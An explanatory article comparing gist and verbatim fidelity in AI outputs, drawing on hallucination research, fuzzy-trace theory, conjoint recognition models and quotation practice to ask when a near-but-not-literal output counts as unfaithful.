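# Gist fidelity and verbatim fidelity: when an AI output that is close to its source but not literal counts as unfaithful

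## Two ways an output can match its source

Gist fidelity and verbatim fidelity are two standards for judging how closely an AI output matches its source. An output has verbatim fidelity when it reproduces the source's exact words, numbers and symbols. It has gist fidelity when it preserves the source's meaning, including its negations, conditions, scope and degree of certainty, whatever the wording. Both names come from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember wording and meaning. People use AI systems for tasks that require different mixtures of the two, such as transcribing a scanned letter, quoting from a report, rewording a draft or summarizing a meeting.

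Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input, so it can convert an image of text into text, which is called optical character recognition (OCR).

Suppose the plan for a clinical trial contains this sentence:

> The trial may be extended to 14 March if fewer than 200 patients enrol.

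Four AI outputs based on it might read:

- (a) "The trial may be extended to 14 March if fewer than 200 patients enrol."
- (b) "If enrolment stays below 200, the study could run until 14 March."
- (c) "The trial will be extended to 14 March if fewer than 200 patients enrol."
- (d) "The trial may be extended to 14 March."

| | Meaning kept | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording kept** | (a) exact copy | (d) exact excerpt, condition missing |
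| **Wording lost** | (b) paraphrase | (c) "will" in place of "may" |

Output (c) is in the bottom row because of a single word, "will". Thirteen of its fourteen words match the source, whereas only five of the paraphrase's twelve words occur there, so anyone who ranked the two by resemblance would wrongly prefer (c). In the original sentence, low enrolment allows an extension, but somebody still has to decide on it. With "will", low enrolment makes the extension certain, and a pharmacist ordering drugs for the trial would order more.

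The excerpt misleads in a different way. A reader who knows that 260 patients have enrolled can tell that the full sentence gives no grounds for an extension, but would still keep March free after reading only the excerpt.

The table simplifies these cases. It groups one changed word with a complete rewrite, and it counts the excerpt as "wording kept" although six of the fourteen words are missing. Even the paraphrase loses some meaning, because without "extended" a reader no longer learns that the trial had an earlier planned end. That hardly matters for most purposes, but it might matter to a lawyer.

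Whether a departure from a source's wording is an error in a given task, and how serious an error, depends partly on the output's claimed fidelity, which is how close to the source it presents itself as being. The paraphrase is a good summary, but it would be a misquotation if it appeared in quotation marks with the trial plan given as its source.

### What "hallucination" covers

Such failures are usually called hallucinations, meaning output that a system presents as fact or as source content although the source or the world does not support it. This definition contains two standards: faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source whether or not the source is true, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a simple example of an answer that meets only the second. If the text given to a model dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model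 answers 1998, the answer is correct but unfaithful. Conversely, if the trial plan contains a misprint, output (a) is faithful but incorrect because it repeats the misprint.

Summarization researchers added a further division. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In its intrinsic example, the article gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the summary gives 2021. In its extrinsic example, the summary mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article doesn't mention China.

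An extrinsic addition can be true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article did not give the year. But over 90% of the extrinsic additions in their sample of one-sentence news summaries were wrong. The models they tested were far weaker than today's.

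Neither group would object to the paraphrase. Maynez and colleagues expressly say that paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the document, are not hallucinations. The two groups' labels fit output (c) much less well. The trial plan leaves open whether an extension will follow low enrolment, so "will" is an extrinsic error by Ji and colleagues' wording. But Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material comes from, which makes the same "will" intrinsic. For them, an intrinsic hallucination takes terms from the document and misrepresents them, as when a summary called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate" and the article did not confirm it.

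The excerpt raises a different problem. Evaluators often treat a summary as faithful if the source entails it, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. Whether the source entails "The trial may be extended to 14 March" depends on the sense of "may". If "may" expresses possibility, the excerpt follows from the full sentence as long as enrolment could still fall short, and a checker that reads it this way will pass the excerpt. If "may" expresses permission, the excerpt does not follow, because it omits the condition on which the plan permits an extension.

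Summaries made of copied text mislead fairly often in practice. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled entirely from sentences, or parts of sentences, in news articles. About 30% had at least one problem. One summary of an article about Mount Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests that they died collecting rubbish, although in the article they died trying to reach the summit.

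The 30% figure should be discounted somewhat, because the most common faults can confuse a reader without creating a false belief. These were a pronoun or similar word with nothing clear to refer to (15.4% of summaries) and a connecting word such as "but" with nothing before it (10.7%). At most 5% of summaries had faults like the one about the climbers, where the source did not entail what the summary said. Another 4.9% were misleading in other ways, such as biased selection, even though the source entailed their content. On the possibility reading, the trial excerpt belongs in this last group.

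Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to keep "hallucination" as a single term by making evaluators state their assumptions. The evaluator first specifies a reference world *W*, which is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a source document, a database or the real world. A view function *V* selects the part of *W* that is relevant to the input, and a conflict policy *P* determines which information takes precedence when two pieces conflict. A truth function *T* then labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination exactly when at least one claim is labeled false.

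Specifying the reference world clears up some old disputes. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address answers that he is fictional and has none. That answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

It does less for the trial sentence. With the trial plan as *W*, the copy and the paraphrase come out true, and so does the excerpt on the possibility reading. The "will" output can receive any of the three values:

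- It is unknown if the evaluator takes the plan to leave the decision open.
- It is false if the evaluator assumes, as Liu and colleagues do in their own summarization example, that the source is a complete account. A complete plan would have recorded a firm commitment.
- It is true if the step that breaks the output into claims ignores the difference between "may" and "will".

Liu and colleagues warn against the last of these, saying that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. Even when everyone follows this warning, the definition covers only false claims, so it doesn't cover a missing condition, or a change of wording that leaves every claim true.

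*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, so an answer that repeats a mistake from that data does not count as one. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) proposes replacing "hallucination" with terms from psychology, such as source amnesia and confabulation. Those terms classify errors by their supposed cause, which does not show whether the error is in the wording or the meaning.

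Two published tests report a "hallucination rate", but they measure different things, and neither measures whether a model can copy a sentence. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles and reports the share of summaries that its detection model judges unsupported by the article. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall with no source document. Its rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to guess. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on the summarization test and 88% on an earlier version of the recall test.

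### Errors that differ in seriousness

Ehud Reiter, who works on computer-generated text at the University of Aberdeen, argues in a September 2025 blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, that a yes-or-no label is too simple for real use. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect. A system that makes more errors can therefore be better if fewer of them do harm.

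The studies he draws on support this. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five practising doctors corrected notes on 57 mock consultations. They listed incorrect statements and omissions separately, and marked an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. Machine-written notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. The consulting doctors' own notes also had errors, averaging 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. The exact averages deserve little weight because the doctors agreed only moderately on what to count, least of all on omissions. The separate list of omissions is more useful, because output (d) is an omission and a count of incorrect statements could miss it.

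In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) examined 60 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors in short AI-written hotel highlights, and estimated how much each would harm the business. They found no actual error in 32 of them. Of the other 28, 13 were unlikely to draw a complaint, 13 might draw one, and 2 were bad enough that a customer would probably want compensation or the company's reputation would suffer.

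The same study also tested LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason to check any judge's error counts against human ones before relying on them.

Reiter overstates how common binary labels are when he writes that almost all the academic work he sees treats hallucination as binary. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Simple labels were more common, with 24 evaluations using a single category and 12 using two classes, but another 20 distinguished several types. Five of the studies did not define hallucination at all.

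Reiter's other main point is that any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. A basketball report reads, "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts." Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team. In the medical study, one note described a patient who had been off sick for a few days as "not working", which reads as though the patient were unemployed.

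That rule counts the excerpt as unfaithful, though most of the other definitions do not. It also counts the paraphrase as unfaithful once somebody puts it in quotation marks, since the reader then believes that the trial plan contains those words. However, the verdict depends on what readers take from a text, and they do not always agree. Reiter himself asks whether an attraction 10 km from a hotel is "close". The rule also gives a harmless misquotation the same label as an invented symptom, so the label still needs a measure of severity and some record of whether the wording or the meaning went wrong.

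The task also matters. Output (b) would be a failure from an OCR system, even if it conveyed the meaning, but acceptable from a summarizer. Even when only the meaning matters, Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarization and in turning tables of data into prose, but higher in open-ended conversation, where developers also want to keep the user engaged.

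## Fuzzy-trace theory: separate memory for wording and for meaning

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory partly to explain why people sincerely remember things that never happened. According to the theory, a person who reads or hears something stores two records of it at the same time. The verbatim trace holds surface features such as spelling, font, colour and the context in which an item appeared. The gist trace holds the item's meaning and its relation to other items. Because the two form in parallel, people don't have to work out the gist later from the stored words, and they can retrieve either trace without the other.

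Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the example of a list containing "pine", "oak" and "willow". If a tester asks whether "maple" was on the list, someone who retrieves verbatim traces can answer that they read the other three words and not that one. Someone who retrieves only the gist, that the list named some trees, may well say yes. The two traces therefore have opposite effects on false memory. But both lead people to say yes to words that were on the list, so a high score on those words does not show which trace people relied on.

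Verbatim traces also become inaccessible sooner than gist traces. A pharmacist who reads the trial plan's sentence about the extension might mistake the paraphrase for the original four days later.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that a false memory can outlast a true one. A child who correctly recognizes a sentence just after hearing it often relies on a verbatim trace that soon becomes inaccessible, whereas a child who wrongly accepts a similar sentence relies on the more stable gist. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports results from three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds that fit this prediction. Gist memory also matures more slowly than verbatim memory, so young children can make fewer errors than adults when a false memory depends on noticing what a set of words has in common.

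### Evidence from sentences and word lists

In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues had people read brief texts and then judge sentences after delays of up to four days. The sentences were exact sentences from the text, paraphrases, inferences from the text, or new sentences that were either related or unrelated to its subject. Memory for the wording and memory for the content decayed at different rates. Some theorists don't accept that this requires separate kinds of memory, and argue that one retention function can describe how people forget exact words, the propositions a text asserts and the inferences readers add to it.

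People can also use a verbatim trace to reject a false memory before they report it. A research summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of a story with the sentences "The bird is inside the cage" and "The cage is under the table". A child who later encounters "The bird is under the table" knows that it fits the story. But a child who can still recall the original sentences will say that this one was not among them. Brainerd and Reyna call this recollection rejection. A similar new item brings back the verbatim trace of the old one, and the person rejects the new item because the two differ.

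Researchers used short narratives to measure how often this happens. Their eight kinds of test statement varied in whether they were consistent with the story, whether they linked two objects that a single sentence had already linked, and whether they contained a word that was not in the story. On the first test, people used recollection rejection for an estimated 49% of the new statements that fitted the story's gist. This figure comes from a statistical model because nobody can directly observe why a person rejected a statement. The rate rose under conditions that should make the wording easier to retrieve, and repeated testing raised it most.

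Errors are much harder to catch with word lists. James Deese, and later Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, devised a test called the DRM paradigm after their initials. Participants study a list of perhaps 12 to 15 words, such as "note", "sound", "piano", "sing", "radio" and "band". All are associated with a word that isn't on the list, in this case "music", which is called the critical lure. On a later recognition test, people often accept the lure about as readily as the words they studied.

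*Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* (Abadie and Rousselle, 2023) cites one experiment in which participants accepted 81% of lures. Many participants in such experiments also report that they remember the moment the lure appeared. The paper cites a rate of 58% for these "remember" judgments, as high as for words that participants had studied. Fuzzy-trace theorists call this phantom recollection and attribute it to gist traces strong enough to produce a vivid but illusory memory of the item itself. A strong feeling of having seen a word is therefore poor evidence that the word was there.

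### Conjoint recognition: three instructions and three kinds of item

In a standard recognition test, people judge only whether an item is old, so their answers mix the two traces. Brainerd, Reyna and a colleague introduced conjoint recognition in 1999 to separate them. Everyone studies the same list and then sees old items, similar new items and unrelated new items. One group must accept only the old items, a second only the similar new items, and a third both.

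In the original version of the theory's predictions, people respond as follows:

| Test item and what the person retrieves | "Accept only old" | "Accept only similar" | "Accept both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old item, its verbatim trace | yes | no | yes |
| Old item, gist only | yes | yes | yes |
| Similar new item, verbatim trace of the old one | no | yes | yes |
| Similar new item, gist only | yes | yes | yes |
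| Unrelated new item | no, unless guessing | no, unless guessing | no, unless guessing |

In the rows for gist, a person sees "oak" and remembers only "some trees". That memory fits both an old word and a similar one, so they will accept "oak" as old if the tester asks for old words and as similar if the tester asks for similar words.

This leads to answers that cannot all be right. No item is both old and similar-but-new, so the acceptance rates under the first two instructions should add up to the rate under the third. Gist retrieval raises all three rates, so it counts twice in the sum but only once in the third rate, and the sum is too large. Bialer and Brainerd (2025), in *Deep distortions in faces and places*, report that an earlier review of 373 recognition studies found strong evidence of this pattern.

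They compare it to a witness who saw a robbery at a petrol station on a street with three. Asked whether it was the BP station, the witness says yes, but might equally have said yes to Shell or ExxonMobil, because each fits the gist. In their own experiments, students judged statements about pictures of famous faces and local buildings, such as whether a portrait showed Alexander Hamilton, or whether it showed "Alexander Hamilton or James Madison". The answers again broke the addition rule, although pictures usually leave better verbatim memories than words do. They analysed the answers and traced the violations to gist retrieval.

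The comparison between instructions also separates recollection rejection from phantom recollection. Let *R* be the probability that a similar new item leads to recollection rejection. If that fails, let *P* be the probability of phantom recollection, and if that fails too, let *S* be the probability that weaker gist makes the item feel familiar. A person with none of these guesses yes with probability *b*, which can differ between instructions. The rates at which people accept a similar new item are then:

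- under "accept only old": (1 − *R*)*P* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *P*)*S* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *P*)(1 − *S*)*b*
- under "accept only similar": *R* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *P*)*S* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *P*)(1 − *S*)*b*

Phantom recollection leads people to accept an item under the first instruction and reject it under the second, and recollection rejection does the reverse. The full model has similar equations for old items. It has nine parameters for nine observed acceptance rates, so researchers usually assume that two of the guessing rates are equal, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing the model.

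### The simplified model and a worked example

Few researchers outside Brainerd's group used the method at first, probably because every comparison needed three groups of people. In 2008 Stahl and Klauer, in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, replaced the three instructions with a single question. Participants see each item once and classify it as old, similar or new. The simplified model has six parameters:

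- *V*ₜ is the probability that an old item brings back its own verbatim trace, which leads to the answer "old".
- *V*ᵣ is the probability that a similar new item brings back the verbatim trace of the old item it resembles, which leads to the answer "similar". This is recollection rejection.
- *G*ₜ and *G*ᵣ are the probabilities of retrieving the gist when no verbatim trace comes to mind, for old items and similar new items respectively.
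- *b* is the probability that a person who retrieves neither trace guesses that the item is either old or similar. Otherwise they answer "new".
- *a* is the probability of choosing "old" over "similar" when the person has ruled out "new" but has no verbatim trace to decide between the two.

The probability of each answer follows from these:

| Answer | Old item | Similar new item | Unrelated new item |
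|---|---|---|---|
| "Old" | *V*ₜ + (1 − *V*ₜ)*G*ₜ*a* + (1 − *V*ₜ)(1 − *G*ₜ)*ba* | (1 − *V*ᵣ)*G*ᵣ*a* + (1 − *V*ᵣ)(1 − *G*ᵣ)*ba* | *ba* |
| "Similar" | (1 − *V*ₜ)*G*ₜ(1 − *a*) + (1 − *V*ₜ)(1 − *G*ₜ)*b*(1 − *a*) | *V*ᵣ + (1 − *V*ᵣ)*G*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + (1 − *V*ᵣ)(1 − *G*ᵣ)*b*(1 − *a*) | *b*(1 − *a*) |
| "New" | (1 − *V*ₜ)(1 − *G*ₜ)(1 − *b*) | (1 − *V*ᵣ)(1 − *G*ᵣ)(1 − *b*) | 1 − *b* |

Suppose that *V*ₜ = 0.5, *G*ₜ = 0.6, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.2, and that people judge 1,000 old words. For 500 of them, they retrieve the verbatim trace and answer "old". For 300 of the other 500, they retrieve the gist, and they call 210 of these "old" and 90 "similar". They retrieve nothing for the remaining 200 words. They guess that 40 of these are old or similar, calling 28 "old" and 12 "similar", and they call the other 160 "new".

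In total, people call 73.8% of the old words "old", 10.2% "similar" and 16% "new". Almost a third of the correct answers (238 of 738) come from people who do not remember the word itself, so the raw score overstates memory for wording.

Researchers work in the other direction, from answers to parameters. With these guessing rates, people call 14% of unrelated words "old", 6% "similar" and 80% "new". The 20% not called "new" give *b* = 0.2, and 14 of those 20 points are "old" answers, so *a* = 0.7. For old words, the 16% of "new" answers are 80% of the cases in which people retrieved neither trace, so those cases make up 20% of the total. The 10.2% of "similar" answers are 30% of the cases in which people ruled out "new" without a verbatim trace, so those cases make up 34%. Guessing accounts for 4 points of that, and gist for the other 30. The cases with neither trace (20%) and with gist alone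 (30%) add up to half of the total. People retrieved a verbatim trace in the other half, so *V*ₜ is 0.5, and *G*ₜ is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6.

The same arithmetic shows how much recollection rejection matters when the strength of the gist stays the same. With *a* and *b* unchanged and *G*ᵣ at 0.6, people wrongly call 42.8% of similar new words "old" if *V*ᵣ is 0.1, and 23.8% if *V*ᵣ is 0.5.

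### Whether the parameters measure what they should

The simplified model has six parameters estimated from six independent proportions, which leaves no data to test it with, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. A better test is to vary something that should affect only one kind of memory and see which parameters change. Stahl and Klauer ran six such experiments.

In one experiment, 21 volunteers studied either one or four words from each DRM list and were tested about 24 hours later. Studying four words instead of one raised *G*ᵣ for the lures from 0.23 to 0.77 but did not significantly change verbatim memory. The participants called 38% of the lures from the four-word lists "old" and 48% "similar". The 38% is well below the 81% acceptance rate that Abadie and Rousselle cite, although the shorter lists, the longer delay and the extra answer option could all have contributed to the difference.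 In another experiment, 20 volunteers studied names of occupations either once or twice. The second presentation raised *V*ₜ from 0.78 to 0.95 and had no significant effect on either gist parameter. Both samples were small, and some of the parameter estimates were very uncertain.

Liu and Brainerd tested the model on a larger scale, using 26 articles that had applied it to a total of 176 experimental conditions. They re-estimated the parameters from the raw data because the original studies had used several versions of the equations. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together. *G*ₜ and *G*ᵣ formed a group, as the theory predicts, but the two verbatim parameters did not. *V*ₜ grouped with the guessing parameter *a*, falling as *a* rose, and *V*ᵣ did not group with any other parameter. When Liu and Brainerd left *a* out of the analysis,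 *V*ₜ and *V*ᵣ grouped together.

They also looked more closely at two studies with enough data on individual participants. In one, the verbatim parameters tended to group together, but the gist parameters did not reliably do so. In the other, the gist parameters grouped together, but *V*ᵣ often grouped with them, which is hard to explain if it measures memory for wording. The first study used new words that were spelled similarly to the old ones, and the second used pictures related by category, so the kind of similarity may explain the different results.

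The effects of experimental changes were clearer. When the studied items had a strong common meaning, *G*ₜ averaged 0.58 and *G*ᵣ averaged 0.67, compared with 0.30 and 0.22 when it was weak. *V*ₜ was practically the same in both conditions (0.65 and 0.64). *V*ₜ was lower in adults over 59 than in adults aged 18 to 35 (0.43 against 0.57), but the two groups barely differed in gist. Repetition raised *V*ₜ in every study Liu and Brainerd reviewed, and they conclude that it raises *V*ₜ much more than the gist parameters. But in the averages they list, *V*ₜ rose from 0.63 to 0.73 while *G*ₜ rose from 0.38 to 0.50.

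The main problem Liu and Brainerd found is with recollection rejection. After they re-estimated the parameters, *V*ᵣ averaged only 0.10, and it was zero in 44% of cases. In the much larger body of research with the original three instructions, the corresponding parameter was zero in 52 of 609 conditions, or 8.5% (the article misprints this as 0.09%). Some of the gap could reflect different materials, so they also compared only experiments with DRM or similar lists and no long delay. In these, the share of zeros was 31% with the simplified method and 12% with the original.

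Their explanation is that the question affects what people retrieve. Someone asked only whether "maple" was on the list has more reason to think back to the listed words than someone choosing among three labels. To check this, they propose an experiment in which people would answer yes or no to "old", then to "similar" and then to "new".

People can use recollection rejection in the three-way test when they are tested on each old item immediately before the similar new one. With that order, Stahl and Klauer found that *V*ᵣ was 0.72 in one experiment and 0.73 in another, compared with 0.05 and 0.33 when the similar item came first. Liu and Brainerd accept that the simplified method validly measures the other three kinds of retrieval, but leave open whether it can measure recollection rejection well. The method also cannot estimate phantom recollection unless researchers drop another parameter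 or collect additional judgments.

### Other explanations of false memory

Activation-monitoring theory is a long-standing rival to fuzzy-trace theory. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* describes it as two operations, activation and monitoring. Concepts form a network in which strong associates, such as "table" and "chair", are close together. Each word on a list activates its own concept, and the activation spreads to nearby concepts. A critical lure is close to every word on the list, so it can become highly active even though it wasn't on the list. At the test, the person has to monitor where that activation came from, and a false memory results if they mistake a word that only came to mind for one they heard.

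The lure is attractive because of its association with the list words in one explanation and because of a shared meaning in the other. DRM lists usually provide both. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* calls these explanations the two main accounts of the effect and notes that they are not mutually exclusive.

Other researchers doubt that two memory processes are necessary. In a global matching model, a person compares the test word with everything in memory at once, and the total similarity determines how likely they are to accept it. A lure that resembles fifteen studied words a little can score as high as a word that matches one of them exactly. *A global matching model of choice and response times* (2026) combines this idea with a race between evidence for "old" and evidence for "new" to account for both people's answers and how long they take. With a single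 retrieval mechanism, the model reproduces several known results, including that longer study improves recognition of list words without changing false recognition, and that pressure to answer fast makes false recognition more common.

A single dimension of memory strength can also explain a pattern often used to argue for two processes. Lures related in meaning to the studied words tend to produce more "remember" judgments, whereas lures that merely sound like the studied words tend to produce more "know" judgments, meaning that the word feels familiar without any specific recollection. *A Single Dimension of Memory Strength Underlies Semantic and Phonological False Memories* found this pattern in 227 students, and a model with one dimension of memory strength fitted their answers almost perfectly. In that model, a "remember" judgment requires stronger evidence than a "know" judgment.

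Bialer and Brainerd argue that if any single quantity determined people's answers, their acceptance of true statements and of similar false ones should rise and fall together. In earlier research on everyday facts, the correlation was zero across statements and only weakly positive across people. This is a serious objection to the simplest single-process models, but low correlations do not always rule out such models. The global matching model can produce a low correlation between false recognition of the two kinds of lure if people give different weights to meaning and to spelling or sound.

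The theory also has limits unrelated to this dispute. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, found it illuminating for false recognition of related words but less useful for misinformation effects, in which people take in false details they encounter after an event. For example, a witness who repeats a false detail from someone else's account may remember that account very well.

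The argument over mechanisms does not affect the difference between an error of wording and an error of meaning. Even the global matching model needs to represent both how words look or sound and what they mean. The disagreement is about whether people retrieve these in one step or two.

### How far the theory applies to language models

A language model that answers questions about a document usually still has the document in its context, the text it can process at one time, whereas a person who takes a DRM test no longer has the list. What counts as memory for wording is therefore very different in the two cases.

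de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, adapted classic psychology experiments for six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used 30 versions of each prompt so that the results would not depend on a particular phrasing. In one experiment, the models had to repeat lists of between 7 and 50 random digits. People manage about seven digits on average. All the models were nearly perfect at every length. Random digits have almost no gist, so the models could not have succeeded by keeping the meaning and rebuilding the list from it. They did worse when they had to give the digits in reverse order, and the smaller models' accuracy fell once the lists exceeded 15 to 20 digits. These models are now well behind the best ones, but even they could copy exactly what was in front of them.

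A DRM list in a prompt should be the same sort of task. To reject "music", the model has to check it against fifteen words that are still available, and a person who could keep looking at the list would rarely make the mistake either. A model that rejects the lures in this setting shows that it can consult a text, but this is not evidence that it resists the kind of false memory that people have.

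In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many search systems use them to find passages related to a question. The researchers took 24 published DRM lists and had the system accept a test word as "old" if its similarity to the studied material reached 0.82, a threshold at which it accepted no unrelated words. The system accepted 58.3% of the critical lures. They give the human rate as about 55%, and conclude that false memories of this kind are already present in the geometry of the embeddings and don't need to be built in.

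The closeness of the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. With one lure per list, 58.3% is 14 lures out of 24, so one more would raise the rate by about four percentage points. The human rate also varies between experiments, up to the 81% that Abadie and Rousselle cite, and the system's rate depends on the threshold. Barman and colleagues did not choose their threshold to match the human figure. They found that lures scored above unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds, which is stronger evidence than the match at one threshold. They also caution that their model was designed for sentences and that other models might give different rates for single words.

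The result shows that similarity of meaning is enough to make the system accept lures, but it does not show that the system has lost the wording. A studied word has exactly the same embedding as its stored copy, so a search for perfect matches would accept every studied word and no lures. The system instead accepts any word whose embedding is close enough to a stored one, including lures. It has no separate step that uses the original wording to reject a word with a similar meaning, so nothing in it corresponds to recollection rejection. In this respect it is more like global matching than fuzzy-trace theory.

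Barman and colleagues also reproduced a human-like forgetting curve, mainly by adding 10,000 competing items to the system's memory. With the same decay over time but no competitors, there was almost no forgetting. This result is relevant to whether a system can find the right item among many. It does not test the claim that people forget wording faster than meaning, because each embedding represents a whole item.

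The comparison with human memory is most useful when a system works by similarity. A program that uses embeddings to find the source of a quotation, and never compares the words, may accept a paraphrase as the original, much as a person who remembers only the gist would. Barman and colleagues note that explicit verification could reduce such errors. Evaluators can also adapt the design of conjoint recognition by asking a model to accept only exact matches, only similar texts, or both.

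The explanation of an individual error carries over to models much less easily. When a person replaces a word with a synonym a day after reading it, a likely reason is that they can no longer retrieve the verbatim trace. A vision-language model that makes the same substitution while transcribing a page still has the page as input, and may have produced the synonym because its language prior made that word more likely. The two errors look identical, but a second look at the source would help the person and might not help the model.

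The same caution applies to the equations. Researchers could sort a language model's answers into "old", "similar" and "new" and calculate *V*ₜ and *G*ₜ from them. But the simplified model can fit almost any set of answers, so the results would look plausible even if the language model had nothing like two traces. Before treating *V*ₜ as a measure of a language model's access to exact wording, researchers would need experiments like Stahl and Klauer's. They could check, for example, that *V*ₜ falls when they blur the source text and stays the same when they add more sentences on the same theme.

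## When an output claims to give exact words

Fuzzy-trace theory explains how people can keep the meaning of a sentence after losing its words. It doesn't settle whether a person, or an AI system, makes a mistake by then writing different words. Editors, judges, linguists and evaluators all have to decide that, and there are four main positions:

- On the strict view, any departure from the source's wording is an error.
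- On the meaning view, a departure is an error only if it changes the meaning.
- On the claim view, it depends on the output's claimed fidelity, so the same words can be wrong in a quotation and fine in a summary.
- On the harm view, it depends on the damage the change does.

The table applies these views to six small changes that leave the ordinary meaning more or less intact.

| Change | Strict view | Meaning view | Claim view | Harm view |
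|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation: a mayor says "We won't raise fares", and an article quotes her as saying "We will not increase fares" | error | no error | error | negligible |
| Transcript: "we was late" becomes "we were late" | error | no error | error in a verbatim transcript, but not in an edited one | slight, unless someone is studying the speaker's dialect |
| Drug dose: "500 micrograms" becomes "0.5 mg" | error | no error | error in a copy of the prescription, but not in an explanation of it | none if everyone converts the units correctly |
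| Statute: "shall" becomes "must" | error | usually no error | error in the text of the statute, but not in a guide to it | possibly serious if a case turns on the word |
| Summary: "rejected the proposal" becomes "turned the proposal down" | error | no error | no error | none |
| Translation: "La séance est levée" becomes "The meeting is closed" | error | no error | no error | none |

Under the strict view, every summary and translation is an error, which nobody believes. Its defenders could restrict it to quotations, transcripts and legal texts, but they would need a reason to treat those differently. The obvious reason is that such texts claim to give the exact words, but accepting that reason means adopting the claim view.

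The meaning view has trouble when the wording is itself the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the true sentence "'Bachelor' has eight letters". Replacing the quoted word with "unmarried man" makes the sentence false, although the two expressions mean much the same. For a similar reason, a linguist who collects verb forms needs "we was" left uncorrected. Even the article about the mayor asserts both that she ruled out higher fares and that she used certain words to do so. If the article's "meaning" includes the second assertion, the meaning view gives the same verdict as the claim view.

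Harm is a better measure of how serious an error is than of whether there is one. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds a single character and could kill a patient, but it is still an error if a pharmacist catches it before anyone takes the drug. Harm can also depend on later events, as when nobody cares about a misquoted "must" until two companies go to court over it.

The claim view fits these cases best, but it needs a limit. Otherwise a system could excuse any error by labelling its output "approximate", even though "50 mg" is wrong in a summary too. Any output that reports a source must preserve its meaning at the level of detail the output gives. If the output also claims to give exact words, it must reproduce them. The user's request matters as well. Someone who asks for the text of a clause and gets a clearly labelled paraphrase hasn't been misled, but still doesn't have the text they asked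 for.

A harder problem is that most claims of fidelity are implicit. Usually the reader has only a pair of quotation marks to show how exact the output is meant to be.

### What quotation marks promise

In "Quotations as Demonstrations" (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued that a person who quotes someone in conversation is demonstrating what they did. A demonstration depicts some aspects of the original and omits or distorts others, so on this account a spoken quotation need not give the speaker's exact words, though most people would say that quotation marks promise them. Someone who imitates a friend's limp wants people to notice the limp and ignore the shoes. Similarly, if a commuter mutters "Lovely, another cancelled train", a friend might later convey her sarcasm accurately in different words: "She was like, 'Oh great, I adore this railway.'"

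Some quotations could not be verbatim. Blackwell et al. (2015) recorded speakers saying "The cows were like, 'Mooo'" and quoting a baby's babble in the same way.

An experiment by Elizabeth Wade and Clark in 1993 suggests that people can quote inexactly even when they remember the exact words. *Telling a Story or Telling it Straight* (Dudukovic, Marsh and Tversky, 2004) reports that participants in the experiment memorized a dialogue and then retold it, either to entertain or to be accurate. They quoted verbatim only when told to be accurate. Everyone had learned the words, so the difference probably came from what people were trying to do rather than from bad memory. Wade and Clark concluded that quotations in real conversation are a stylistic device for making a story more entertaining, and are often inaccurate.

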